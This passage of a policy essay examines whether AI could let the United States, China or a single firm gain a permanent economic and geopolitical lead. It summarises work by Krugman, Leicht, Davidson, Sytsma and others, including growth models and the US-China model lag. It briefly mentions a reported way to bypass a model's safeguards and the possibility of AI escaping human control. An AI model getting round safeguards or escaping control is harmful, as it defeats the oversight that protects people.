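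This premise would be false if later generations could undo whatever happened. Commenters on Rudolf's essay pointed out that most powerful groups in history eventually lost their power. No state has yet run on AI officials, so there is little evidence for permanent effects, but there is much better evidence for effects that last for decades. In 1945 the winners of the Second World War gave five countries permanent seats and a veto on the United Nations Security Council. Britain and France still have theirs, although their share of the world economy has shrunk greatly, while India, the most populous country, has no permanent seat.

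Another objection is that people could leave these problems to a superintelligence that reliably worked for their good. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arise before such a system exists, and that some solutions are available only early on. For example, countries have a reason to sign an agreement to share power while none of them knows who will end up strongest, but a country already far ahead has much less to gain.

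### Do countries compete at all?

Paul Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994) is the best-known attack on the idea of national competitiveness. Krugman, an economist, was responding to politicians such as Bill Clinton, who had compared each nation to a big corporation competing in the global marketplace. He pointed out that Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so when Pepsi does well, it is usually at Coke's expense, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. If Japanese workers become more productive, their wages rise, they buy more from abroad, and they sell better or cheaper goods to everyone else.

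He also tested the idea with American data, comparing growth in what the country produces per hour of work with growth in what it can buy, which values exports by the imports they pay for. If foreign competitors were making Americans poorer, purchasing power would grow much more slowly than output per hour. Between 1959 and 1973 output per hour grew by 1.85 per cent a year and purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. Between 1973 and 1990 they grew by 0.73 and 0.65 per cent a year. Over 90 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power therefore came from slower productivity growth at home. Exports were only about a tenth of the American economy, so Americans' living standards depended mainly on how productively they worked for one another.

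ITIF (2011), a technology think tank in Washington, argued that people who deny they are in a race will one day find that they have lost ten million manufacturing jobs and have 10 per cent unemployment. Unemployment is a poor example of the harm from losing the race, because it had jumped during the financial crisis a few years earlier. Lost factories are a better example, but mainly because a country may need them in a war, which is a different concern from living standards.

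Krugman accepted that there is "always a rivalry for status and power" in which faster-growing countries rise, and denied only that this rivalry makes the others poorer. The argument that competitiveness matters during the transition is mostly about power, so it can be true even if he is right about trade. In the earlier example, AI raised income per person to $100,000 in one country and $400,000 in another. If both spend 3 per cent of income on defence, they spend $3,000 and $12,000 per person. The slower country would have to spend 12 per cent to match its neighbour, so it is much weaker relative to it even though its people are twice as rich as before.

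### Contests that only the better system wins

AI may also make rivalry matter more than it did in Krugman's day. For many purposes an older system is good enough. A farmer who uses AI to identify a crop disease loses nothing if someone abroad has a better model. But Anton Leicht (2026) argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that AI systems compete directly with each other in cyberattack and defence, financial trading and perhaps the large-scale supply of services. A bank's defences may stop every attack by last year's AI but fail against this year's. The same could be true of military uses.

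Falling prices don't help the weaker side in such a contest. If both sides' systems become ten times cheaper, each can run ten times as many, and the side with the better system still wins.

In AI, money mainly buys compute. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74 per cent in May 2025. The figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, so the true share could be quite different. The paper also reports that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out government spending, which was expected to reach about $56 billion in China in 2025. Nearly all Chinese models had been trained on American hardware,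 which gave Washington a way to slow China that greater wealth alone would not have provided.

Small economies can have this kind of power too. Leicht lists the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the most advanced chips, along with South Korea's memory makers and Taiwan's chip factories. But a country could raise its income a good deal through tourism and gain almost no say over AI, so it is only partly true that economic strength brings influence. A large economy provides tax revenue, which pays for defence, power stations and data centres, but bargaining power also depends on having something that AI developers can't easily get elsewhere.

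For most individuals, wealth brings almost no influence over AI. A household with $25,000 in shares has no effect on where companies build data centres or how governments use AI, and has more influence through its votes. It still has good reasons to save, in case someone loses a job or the transition is long. Only someone with a stake as large as Musk's can expect wealth to bring control. Companies are in between, and those that develop AI argue that they need revenue to stay close enough to the frontier to influence what happens.

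### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A country could avoid much of this problem if it could always buy the best AI from abroad. Leicht doubts that it can. American developers and officials worry that rivals will use the best models' answers to train cheap copies, that criminals will misuse the models, and that there won't be enough compute for everyone. All three worries give them a reason to serve trusted American customers first.

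Leicht gives several examples from 2026. In April Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a chosen group, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first list included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add more, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI then limited the release of Daybreak, its cybersecurity model. According to Leicht, an executive order later gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. He calculates that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start.

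In the best-documented case, Anthropic received an order on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that it made no exception for allied countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

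Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

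The episode shows that a government can take the best AI away from its allies in a single evening. It is weaker evidence for the lasting American head start that Leicht fears, because the controls lasted 18 days, Americans lost access too, and foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. A two-month delay would hardly matter to the farmer with the diseased crop, but it could give someone with the newer model time to find and use a weakness in a bank's systems before the bank could look for it.

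### Leicht's case against self-sufficiency

Leicht is concerned with the 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money, but Portuguese or Malaysian workers can't, even if American AI caused their job losses. Leicht expects such countries to keep growing and their people to live well by today's standards. But their exports would buy an ever smaller share of the world's output, and they would have little military or economic leverage over the countries pulling ahead. He calls this condition the permanent periphery.

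Leicht thinks the most likely way for middle powers (rich countries without frontier AI) to end up on the periphery is by building their own AI to avoid being cut off. They lack the talent and capital to catch up, and the leaders are using their best models and revenues to build better models. A government that wants a national champion would therefore have to make its firms and public offices buy a worse product. Those firms would then struggle against foreign competitors with better AI, and the government would have to protect them too. Each round of protection would make it more painful to reopen the economy.

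Protection has worked before in South Korea and Taiwan, which sheltered their industries and later competed successfully abroad. Leicht answers that both were growing faster than the rest of the world, so they were catching up while they sheltered. Ageing European countries that protect themselves against AI would grow more slowly than the leaders and fall further behind.

He would rather see these countries trade for access to the best models. American developers are short of sites and electricity, so a country could host their data centres in return for guaranteed access. Others could bargain with military bases or vital exports. He also recommends that they expand industries AI will continue to need, such as precision manufacturing in Germany, Italy and Japan. Finally, he suggests they make it easier for workers to change jobs, as Denmark does by combining weak job protection with generous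 unemployment insurance and retraining.

Leicht argues that Washington would find it hard to break a hosting agreement because it would lose the use of compute that American companies had already paid for. This is a real deterrent, but the order of June 2026 came without warning and applied to foreigners wherever they were, and a government that is frightened enough might accept some idle data centres. Keeping a good downloadable model running on domestic computers would be a cheaper precaution than building a national champion, and nobody could switch it off from abroad. The model would be behind the frontier, but it could keep hospitals and tax offices working. This option may not stay available, because Leicht warns that Chinese firms, which publish many of these models, seem to be stopping.

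### Would poorer countries keep catching up?

Leicht assumes that countries outside the frontier will still get richer in absolute terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that some of them may get poorer. Krugman accepted that this could happen in principle. If a country's export prices keep falling relative to its import prices, its people can become more productive and still be able to buy less. He found no sign of this in the United States, Europe or Japan, but a poor country that relies on exporting goods made with cheap labour, such as clothes or toys, is more exposed.

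Korinek and Stiglitz model world output as

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. Suppose there are two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.3 to 0.4. World output rises by 7 per cent, but wages fall by 8 per cent, because workers receive a smaller share of an output that has grown only a little. A country whose people own no capital and sell only their labour becomes 8 per cent poorer while the world becomes richer. With five units of capital per worker, the same change would raise wages slightly, because machines would be plentiful and the extra output from using them would be larger.

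A national government can tax those who gain and compensate those who lose, but no institution can do this between countries on the scale required. Korinek and Stiglitz add that oil exporters could be hurt in a similar way if AI helped other countries use less oil.

In the longer term, poor countries could lose their most successful way of becoming rich. Half a century ago, South Korea rejected advice to concentrate on growing rice. It exported cheap manufactured goods, learned from making them and moved on to more complex products. If robots can sew and assemble more cheaply than the poorest workers, companies will have little reason to move factories to poor countries, and those countries will lose both the jobs and the learning. They would also find it harder to learn directly from the leaders in AI, because private companies keep much of the knowledge about it to themselves.

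Trammell argues that full automation would end the poorest countries' growth advantage. For about 75 years, these countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment makes idle or poorly equipped workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, each country's income per person would depend mainly on how much capital per person it started with. Natural resources would help only some countries, since these resources account for about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half of South Africa's.

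Korinek and Stiglitz say that none of this is certain. Higher returns lead people to build more capital, which raises wages again in the long run, unless land or natural resources are too scarce or machines replace workers completely. Some inventions also increase the demand for labour by helping people do their jobs better. For example, an AI that reads medical scans could leave a doctor more time to talk to patients.

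The Council of Economic Advisers' paper examines whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, like the one after the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. It doesn't settle the question. It shows that the United States leads in investment and in the number of large models, but these are inputs. It also deliberately leaves out AGI, because AGI would lead to a very different world. The estimates it collects for less capable AI range from a gain of about 1 per cent in the level of output to 45 per cent.

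One of the paper's figures also shows how misleading shares can be. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, which the paper describes as Europe's decline. But the average European is far richer than in 1980, and much of the fall happened because China, India and other poor countries grew faster, which is welcome.

#### The case that cheap AI helps the poor most

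The same paper contains much of the evidence for the opposite view. Besides rapidly falling AI prices, it reports a narrow gap between the leading countries' models. Only seven countries have a model among the world's best 200, but the best model from the last of them, Israel, is 11 months behind the American frontier. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, more than their share of the world economy. The technologies of the Industrial Revolution took generations to spread as far. Many poor countries adopted mobile phones without building a full landline network, and they might similarly use AI on phones without first building data centres.

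Cheap AI could also benefit poorer people more. Suppose free medical and farming advice is worth $500 a year to each recipient. Under logarithmic utility, it adds about 22 times as much wellbeing for a person on $2,000 a year as for a person on $50,000. The difference could be even larger because many people in rich countries can already see a doctor.

Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of AI use in 2024, partly because many of their people have no electricity. AI's advice is also worth less where there is no medicine or fertiliser to buy. A country could gain from buying cheap AI but lose income from selling cheap labour, and the net effect depends on how much of its income comes from exports that machines can make.

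The optimistic case seems stronger while AI mostly helps people do their jobs, particularly for middle-income countries with reliable power and internet access, but Korinek and Stiglitz's case becomes stronger as machines get closer to replacing workers. Even the optimistic case is about absolute gains. A country that gets every new model 11 months late may be much better off than it would be without them and still lose every contest that depends on having the latest model.

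### Does it matter who has the influence?

Someone who accepts everything so far could still ask why it matters who leads if everyone becomes rich. Who leads would matter little if every plausible leader would make much the same decisions, or if AI systems escaped human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that the future depends only on whether people keep control of AI. Even if people do keep control, someone still has to decide who may own AI armies, how to divide resources in space and whether AI systems should have rights.

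The kind of government that leads could affect all of this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that very fast industrial growth might favour authoritarian governments. In the earlier example of a machine-driven economy, people reinvested half of the output and the economy grew by 15 per cent a year. If a government forced its people to reinvest 80 per cent, the economy would grow by 27 per cent a year. After ten years it would be 2.7 times as large as a rival economy that started at the same size and reinvested only half. In today's economies, a high savings rate brings a much smaller advantage because machines need workers.

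But democracies also neglect outsiders. An elected government issued the order that cut off Fable 5, and the foreigners named in the order could not vote for that government. So people in most countries have reason to care about both who leads and how much the leader needs them.

This premise supports racing less than it seems to. Every contender can believe it would use power better than its rivals, but they can't all be right. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes Donald Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from similar worries about power, but recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Under their approach, a country needs enough economic strength that others can't ignore it or cut it off. That is a more modest goal than coming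 first, and many countries can achieve it at once.

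## Could an early economic lead become permanent?

Most countries can stay strong enough to matter only if the leader does not keep pulling away. Early leads have usually shrunk. Britain industrialised first, but the United States had the larger economy by 1900. Japan, South Korea and China later grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had invented. This spread of technology through trade, copying or theft is called technological diffusion. AGI could break the pattern if it let the leading country grow faster than others could by copying its technology.

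### An economy that grows faster as it gets bigger

Tom Davidson argues that this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he holds his conclusions lightly. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep their relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects growth itself to keep speeding up after AGI, once machines can build more machines. He represents this with the equation

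Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k measures how strongly size drives growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies it to two economies of sizes 1 and 0.5, with k = 0.05.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate (% a year) | Smaller economy | Its growth rate (% a year) | Ratio of sizes |
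|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 18 | 10 | 50 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 11 |

If both economies had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. The equation gives the larger economy an infinite size in year 20, so it can only describe the years before energy, land or some other limit slows growth.

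The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 20 years later. It reaches size 1 in year 20, which is where the larger economy began. The delay never changes, but it leaves the smaller economy proportionally further behind when the leader is growing by 50 per cent a year than when it is growing by 5. In a similar example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 per cent a year. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. He thinks output could eventually double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists expect far slower growth.

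### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other share much of their growth, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as one economy. Forming a bloc can therefore change which economy ends up largest. Suppose the smaller economy in the table forms a bloc with a third economy of size 0.6. Their combined size is 1.1, only a tenth more than the leader's, but after 18 years the bloc is 11 times as large as the leader.

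The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country can be sure of outgrowing the rest only if it already produces more than half. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20 to 67 per cent.

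The British precedent is weak. Britain took four centuries to multiply its share of world output by eight from a base of 1 per cent, and it never came close to half. Going from a quarter to nearly three-quarters would be much harder.

An alliance could reach half of world output more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent, so losing any one of them would take the group below half.

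No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing chips before it could make advanced ones alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

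He expects the cost to be brief if output is doubling every year or faster. If growth is still slow, the cost is much larger. Cutting both economies in the table to a third of their size also cuts their growth rates to a third. The leader then takes 54 years instead of 18 to become 11 times as large as its rival, which would give the rival a long time to copy the leader.

### Can the others copy fast enough?

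Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to its rivals. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Customers can train their own systems on the answers of a model they pay for, and engineers can take apart any foreign robot or phone they buy.

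In the table, the smaller economy could keep its relative size only if copying added 2.5 percentage points to its growth rate in the first year, 6.7 points in year 10 and 45.5 points in year 18. China grew faster than the United States by more than 6.7 points a year for much of the two decades after 1990. Small countries have occasionally gained more than 45.5 points from oil, as Guyana did in 2022, when its output grew by about 63 per cent. No country has come close to a gain of that size by copying technology, so the smaller economy could keep its relative size only if copying sped up along with the rest of the economy.

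Commenters on Davidson's essay disagreed about whether an early lead would become permanent. One argued that it could because people copy technology at a human pace. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, German engineers, for example, would still need months or years to take apart a new product, by which time it would be obsolete. A six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead today. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people would know the secrets once AI systems did the research.

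Davidson replied that other countries would also use AI to copy, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. The commenter expected those countries' AI to be too far behind to help.

Their disagreement depends partly on timing. Davidson thinks progress in AI software will eventually slow down, letting other countries obtain AI about as good as the leader's. Those countries could then catch up if factories still needed years to multiply. The commenter expected factories to multiply while AI was still improving, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful machinery before anyone caught up.

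### Who would want to stop the copying?

Davidson expects diffusion mainly for commercial reasons. An American AI that can design an excellent robot still needs factories, raw materials and, at first, human labor, and most of these are outside the United States. An American company would therefore sell its AI's services to a German manufacturer, which would make the robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

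Some commenters found this too hopeful, because Europeans built railways and factories in Africa and India without making the people there rich. Davidson acknowledged that the comparison had force, but noted that the German government could tax what companies produced on its territory. His reply assumes Germany could still enforce its tax laws against a much stronger country.

Each sale benefits both the American company and the German manufacturer, but it also teaches other Germans a little about how to make the technology, which lowers the American share of future world output. Neither company has a reason to take that into account. A government that wanted to dominate would have to block thousands of profitable sales and make its own country poorer in the short run. American companies would lose business to Chinese ones, and many Americans would dislike shutting out fellow democracies.

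He thinks two groups might nevertheless make the effort. One is a small group that has seized power in a coup and could use obedient AI systems to control the economy. The other is an alliance of democracies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a small-scale attempt at this. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

Members of such a bloc might fear being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson expects this fear to matter less if the members share an ideology, or if the bloc is a single country whose government can prevent a split.

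He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower income for a while and made a well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He does not know whether either would make that effort.

A single company would be easier to coordinate, but it would start much smaller. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, it would have to double its factories and robots every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances somewhat, because it could start with far more powerful AI, but he still thought success unlikely.

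### Space and nuclear weapons

A leader could also make its position permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of the world's output when it becomes possible to collect the rest of that energy, and claims 90 per cent of what can be collected. Once technology stops improving, other countries could copy everything the leader knows, but they would still have only a tenth of the energy.

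Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources in space. It might if the first country to arrive could claim everything, but other countries would have strong reasons to resist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it might be hard to enforce against a country with 90 per cent of the world's output.

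A larger economy does not give a country complete power over a rival with nuclear weapons. One critic pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but answered that a country with such a large economic lead would probably also develop the means to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could use them. Until it did, its rivals could be much poorer and still be safe from conquest.

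### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson treats diffusion as an objection to a simple equation, whereas Sytsma (2026) includes it in his model from the start in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that keeps growing because it reinforces itself, and that the follower cannot realistically close.

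His model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and power. He measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Apart from a temporary head start, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

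- Change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- Change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap
- Change in hardware gap = m × income gap − e × hardware gap

The numbers b and c describe a feedback loop in which companies that use AI more widely learn how to improve it (b), and better AI leads more companies to use it (c). The number m measures how fast the leader turns extra income into extra hardware, while d and e measure how fast the follower catches up in AI use and hardware. If a is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap shrinks. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader invent still better AI, and the gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls a positive value an intelligence explosion.

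Suppose a = −0.2 and d = 0.2, so that the technology gap and the deployment gap would each shrink by about a fifth in a year on their own. If both gaps start at 0.5, the leader's income is about 2.7 times the follower's. Copying at first lowers the technology gap by 0.1 a year. If b is 0.25, wider use adds 0.125 a year, so the technology gap grows anyway. If c is also 0.25, the deployment gap grows just as fast, and after 20 years the leader's income is about 15 times the follower's. If b and c are both 0.15, wider use at first adds only 0.075 a year, both gaps shrink, and after 20 years the leader's income is about 1.4 times the follower's. With plentiful hardware and a negative a, the lead grows if b × c is larger than d times the absolute value of a.

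Hardware interrupts this loop when the leader wants to use more AI than its chips can run. The shortage holds the leader back at first. But a richer bloc can build chip factories and power stations faster, and if it builds them quickly enough, the shortage hurts the follower more and makes it harder to catch up.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the rest.

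The model was stable in about 21 per cent of the runs, meaning that early leads faded. In another 28 per cent the lead was self-reinforcing but did not produce a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, and in the remaining 51 per cent it did. In the 28 per cent group, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower by year 20, so a widening lead can still be hard to see after two decades. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap from equality in 20 years.

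A longer head start affected how far leads widened but hardly affected how often they did. With slow investment and a three-month head start, 39 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62 per cent with fast investment and a 24-month head start.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 (96 per cent) of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. In 80 of the other 82, the leader pulled away by turning its income into hardware. The loop between use and technology was the main cause in only the other two, because a shortage of hardware usually interrupted it.

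The 51 per cent is the share of runs in which one bloc became a hundred times as rich as the other, not the probability that this will happen. Sytsma drew each number from a range chosen to cover many possible futures, giving every value in the range the same weight. The range for a runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of it is positive, so about five-eighths of the runs have an intelligence explosion before anything else happens. In this model a positive a always makes leads widen. The choice of range therefore accounts for about 62 percentage points of the 79 per cent of runs in which the lead was self-reinforcing.

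Sytsma calculated the top of the range from estimates of how fast AI software improves. Recent progress has been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and he assumes that AI researchers would make it four times as fast. He also assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the top would be about 0.21, and about two-fifths of the range would be positive.

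His tables allow a rough estimate for each case. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those (78 per cent) reached the hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative a, and 82 of those (roughly 5 per cent) reached it. On these figures, a 10 per cent chance of a self-reinforcing technological lead implies about a 13 per cent chance of a hundredfold gap, and a 30 per cent chance implies about 27 per cent.

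These figures still depend on the other ranges. Sytsma drew b and c from between 0 and 1, and says that no evidence exists for either. Their average of 0.5 is twice the value that was enough to widen the lead in the example above.

### Could the follower stop it late?

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use once the leader was already five times as rich. Denial cuts the leader's supply of advanced chips and of the materials and equipment it needs to make more. Containment persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

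| Policy by the follower | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion (%) | Prevented, without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium denial | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Strong containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Strong denial fails against an intelligence explosion because it lowers *a* by only about 0.06. If *a* starts at 0.25, the middle of its positive range, it falls to 0.19, and the technology gap still widens by itself. In runs where the gap still reached a hundredfold, strong denial delayed that point by 1.3 years on average. Without an intelligence explosion, the leader depends on several links between income, hardware and use, and weakening all of them at once usually stops the process. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs, so it is less precise than it looks.

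Acting earlier helped in both cases. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that intelligence explosions would otherwise have caused, if the follower started while the gap was still small.

Sytsma does not explain how the follower would do any of this. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to cut the leader off from chips and materials, which it could do only if it controlled something irreplaceable, such as ASML's machines. So far the restrictions have gone the other way, with the United States, the leader, limiting chip sales to China.

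### What the model leaves out

Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts. He assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that people can deploy it reliably and that it stays under control. He shows that a lead can still reinforce itself when AI replaces labour only partly, although it would turn into income more slowly while people remained important to production.

Several of his simplifications probably exaggerate how far leads would grow. He leaves out trade between the blocs, through which Davidson expects most copying to happen. He also assumes that each feedback stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. He notes that if copying became more worthwhile as the follower fell further behind, the gap could become very large but stop short of growing forever. And he leaves out the alliances other countries might form against the leader, which Davidson argues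 could be enough to defeat the leader.

Other simplifications may work in the opposite direction. A rich bloc could attract skilled immigrants. The model also assumes competitive markets, but a few companies might come to control the supply of AI. Sytsma takes no view on whether a dominant bloc would be good or bad for the world, or whether it would use its wealth to coerce anyone.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

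The model's most important number, a, has no agreed value, but competition between the United States and China provides some evidence about how fast AI spreads. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In July 2026 America's lead in AI briefly seemed to have disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage like this depends heavily on how a test awards points and does not show how long the country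 behind would need to catch up.

More recent estimates put China several months behind the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. On one widely used index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

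All of these comparisons start from a model's release date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The lag has stayed within several months for three years, which is consistent with technology spreading quickly. If *a* were strongly positive, the lag should have grown. This is weaker evidence about the future, because AI was not yet doing most AI research in those years, and the feedback would be strongest once it does.

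A constant lag could also become more serious as growth speeds up, as in Davidson's equation. Suppose one economy is seven months behind another on the same path. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader is only about 1 per cent larger. If output doubles every year, the leader is 50 per cent larger, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as large. However, a lag in AI models does not have to produce an equal lag in the whole economy.

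### How Chinese companies keep up, and how Americans try to stop them

The lag is surprisingly short. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on the past relationship between compute and performance, it would expect a lag of about 13 months. The actual lag is about six and a half months shorter, which the institute attributes to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

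ChinaTalk describes other ways Chinese companies can stay close behind American ones. Training data and practice tasks that American companies buy at a high price become much cheaper a few months later. Chinese researchers read what Americans publish and hear which methods work, so they avoid paying for experiments that fail. Chinese companies also invent their own methods, especially for saving compute, but American companies can copy those.

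Davidson thought a permanent lead would require an effort to block diffusion, and American developers have begun an effort of this kind. Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and measures against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It has a commercial interest in these measures because Chinese companies compete with it at much lower prices.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and try to detect anyone who collects answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers obtain 90 to 99 per cent less data as a result. The US Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed new models because of the tighter rules.

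The barriers are incomplete. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through computers in other countries. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect programming skill, because a customer who uses AI to write software can see every file it edits and every test it runs. Davidson's commercial argument applies here too, since an American company that wanted to stop distillation completely would have to turn away many paying customers.

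China may also benefit from a feedback loop. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that wide adoption helps them improve the models, which leads to more adoption. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. In Sytsma's terms, a follower can benefit from the link between use and technology if its AI is more widely used. But a company learns less from a model running on someone else's computer than from one it runs itself, and free downloads bring in little money. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

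### The compute gap

The two countries are much further apart in hardware than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects 141,000 by early 2028.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's analysis, reports that this is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. China is held back by its chips rather than its electricity supply. With the same amount of power, a data centre using Chinese chips would do only about 40 per cent as much computing as one using Nvidia's latest chips. Epoch expects the gap to narrow, but not to close this decade.

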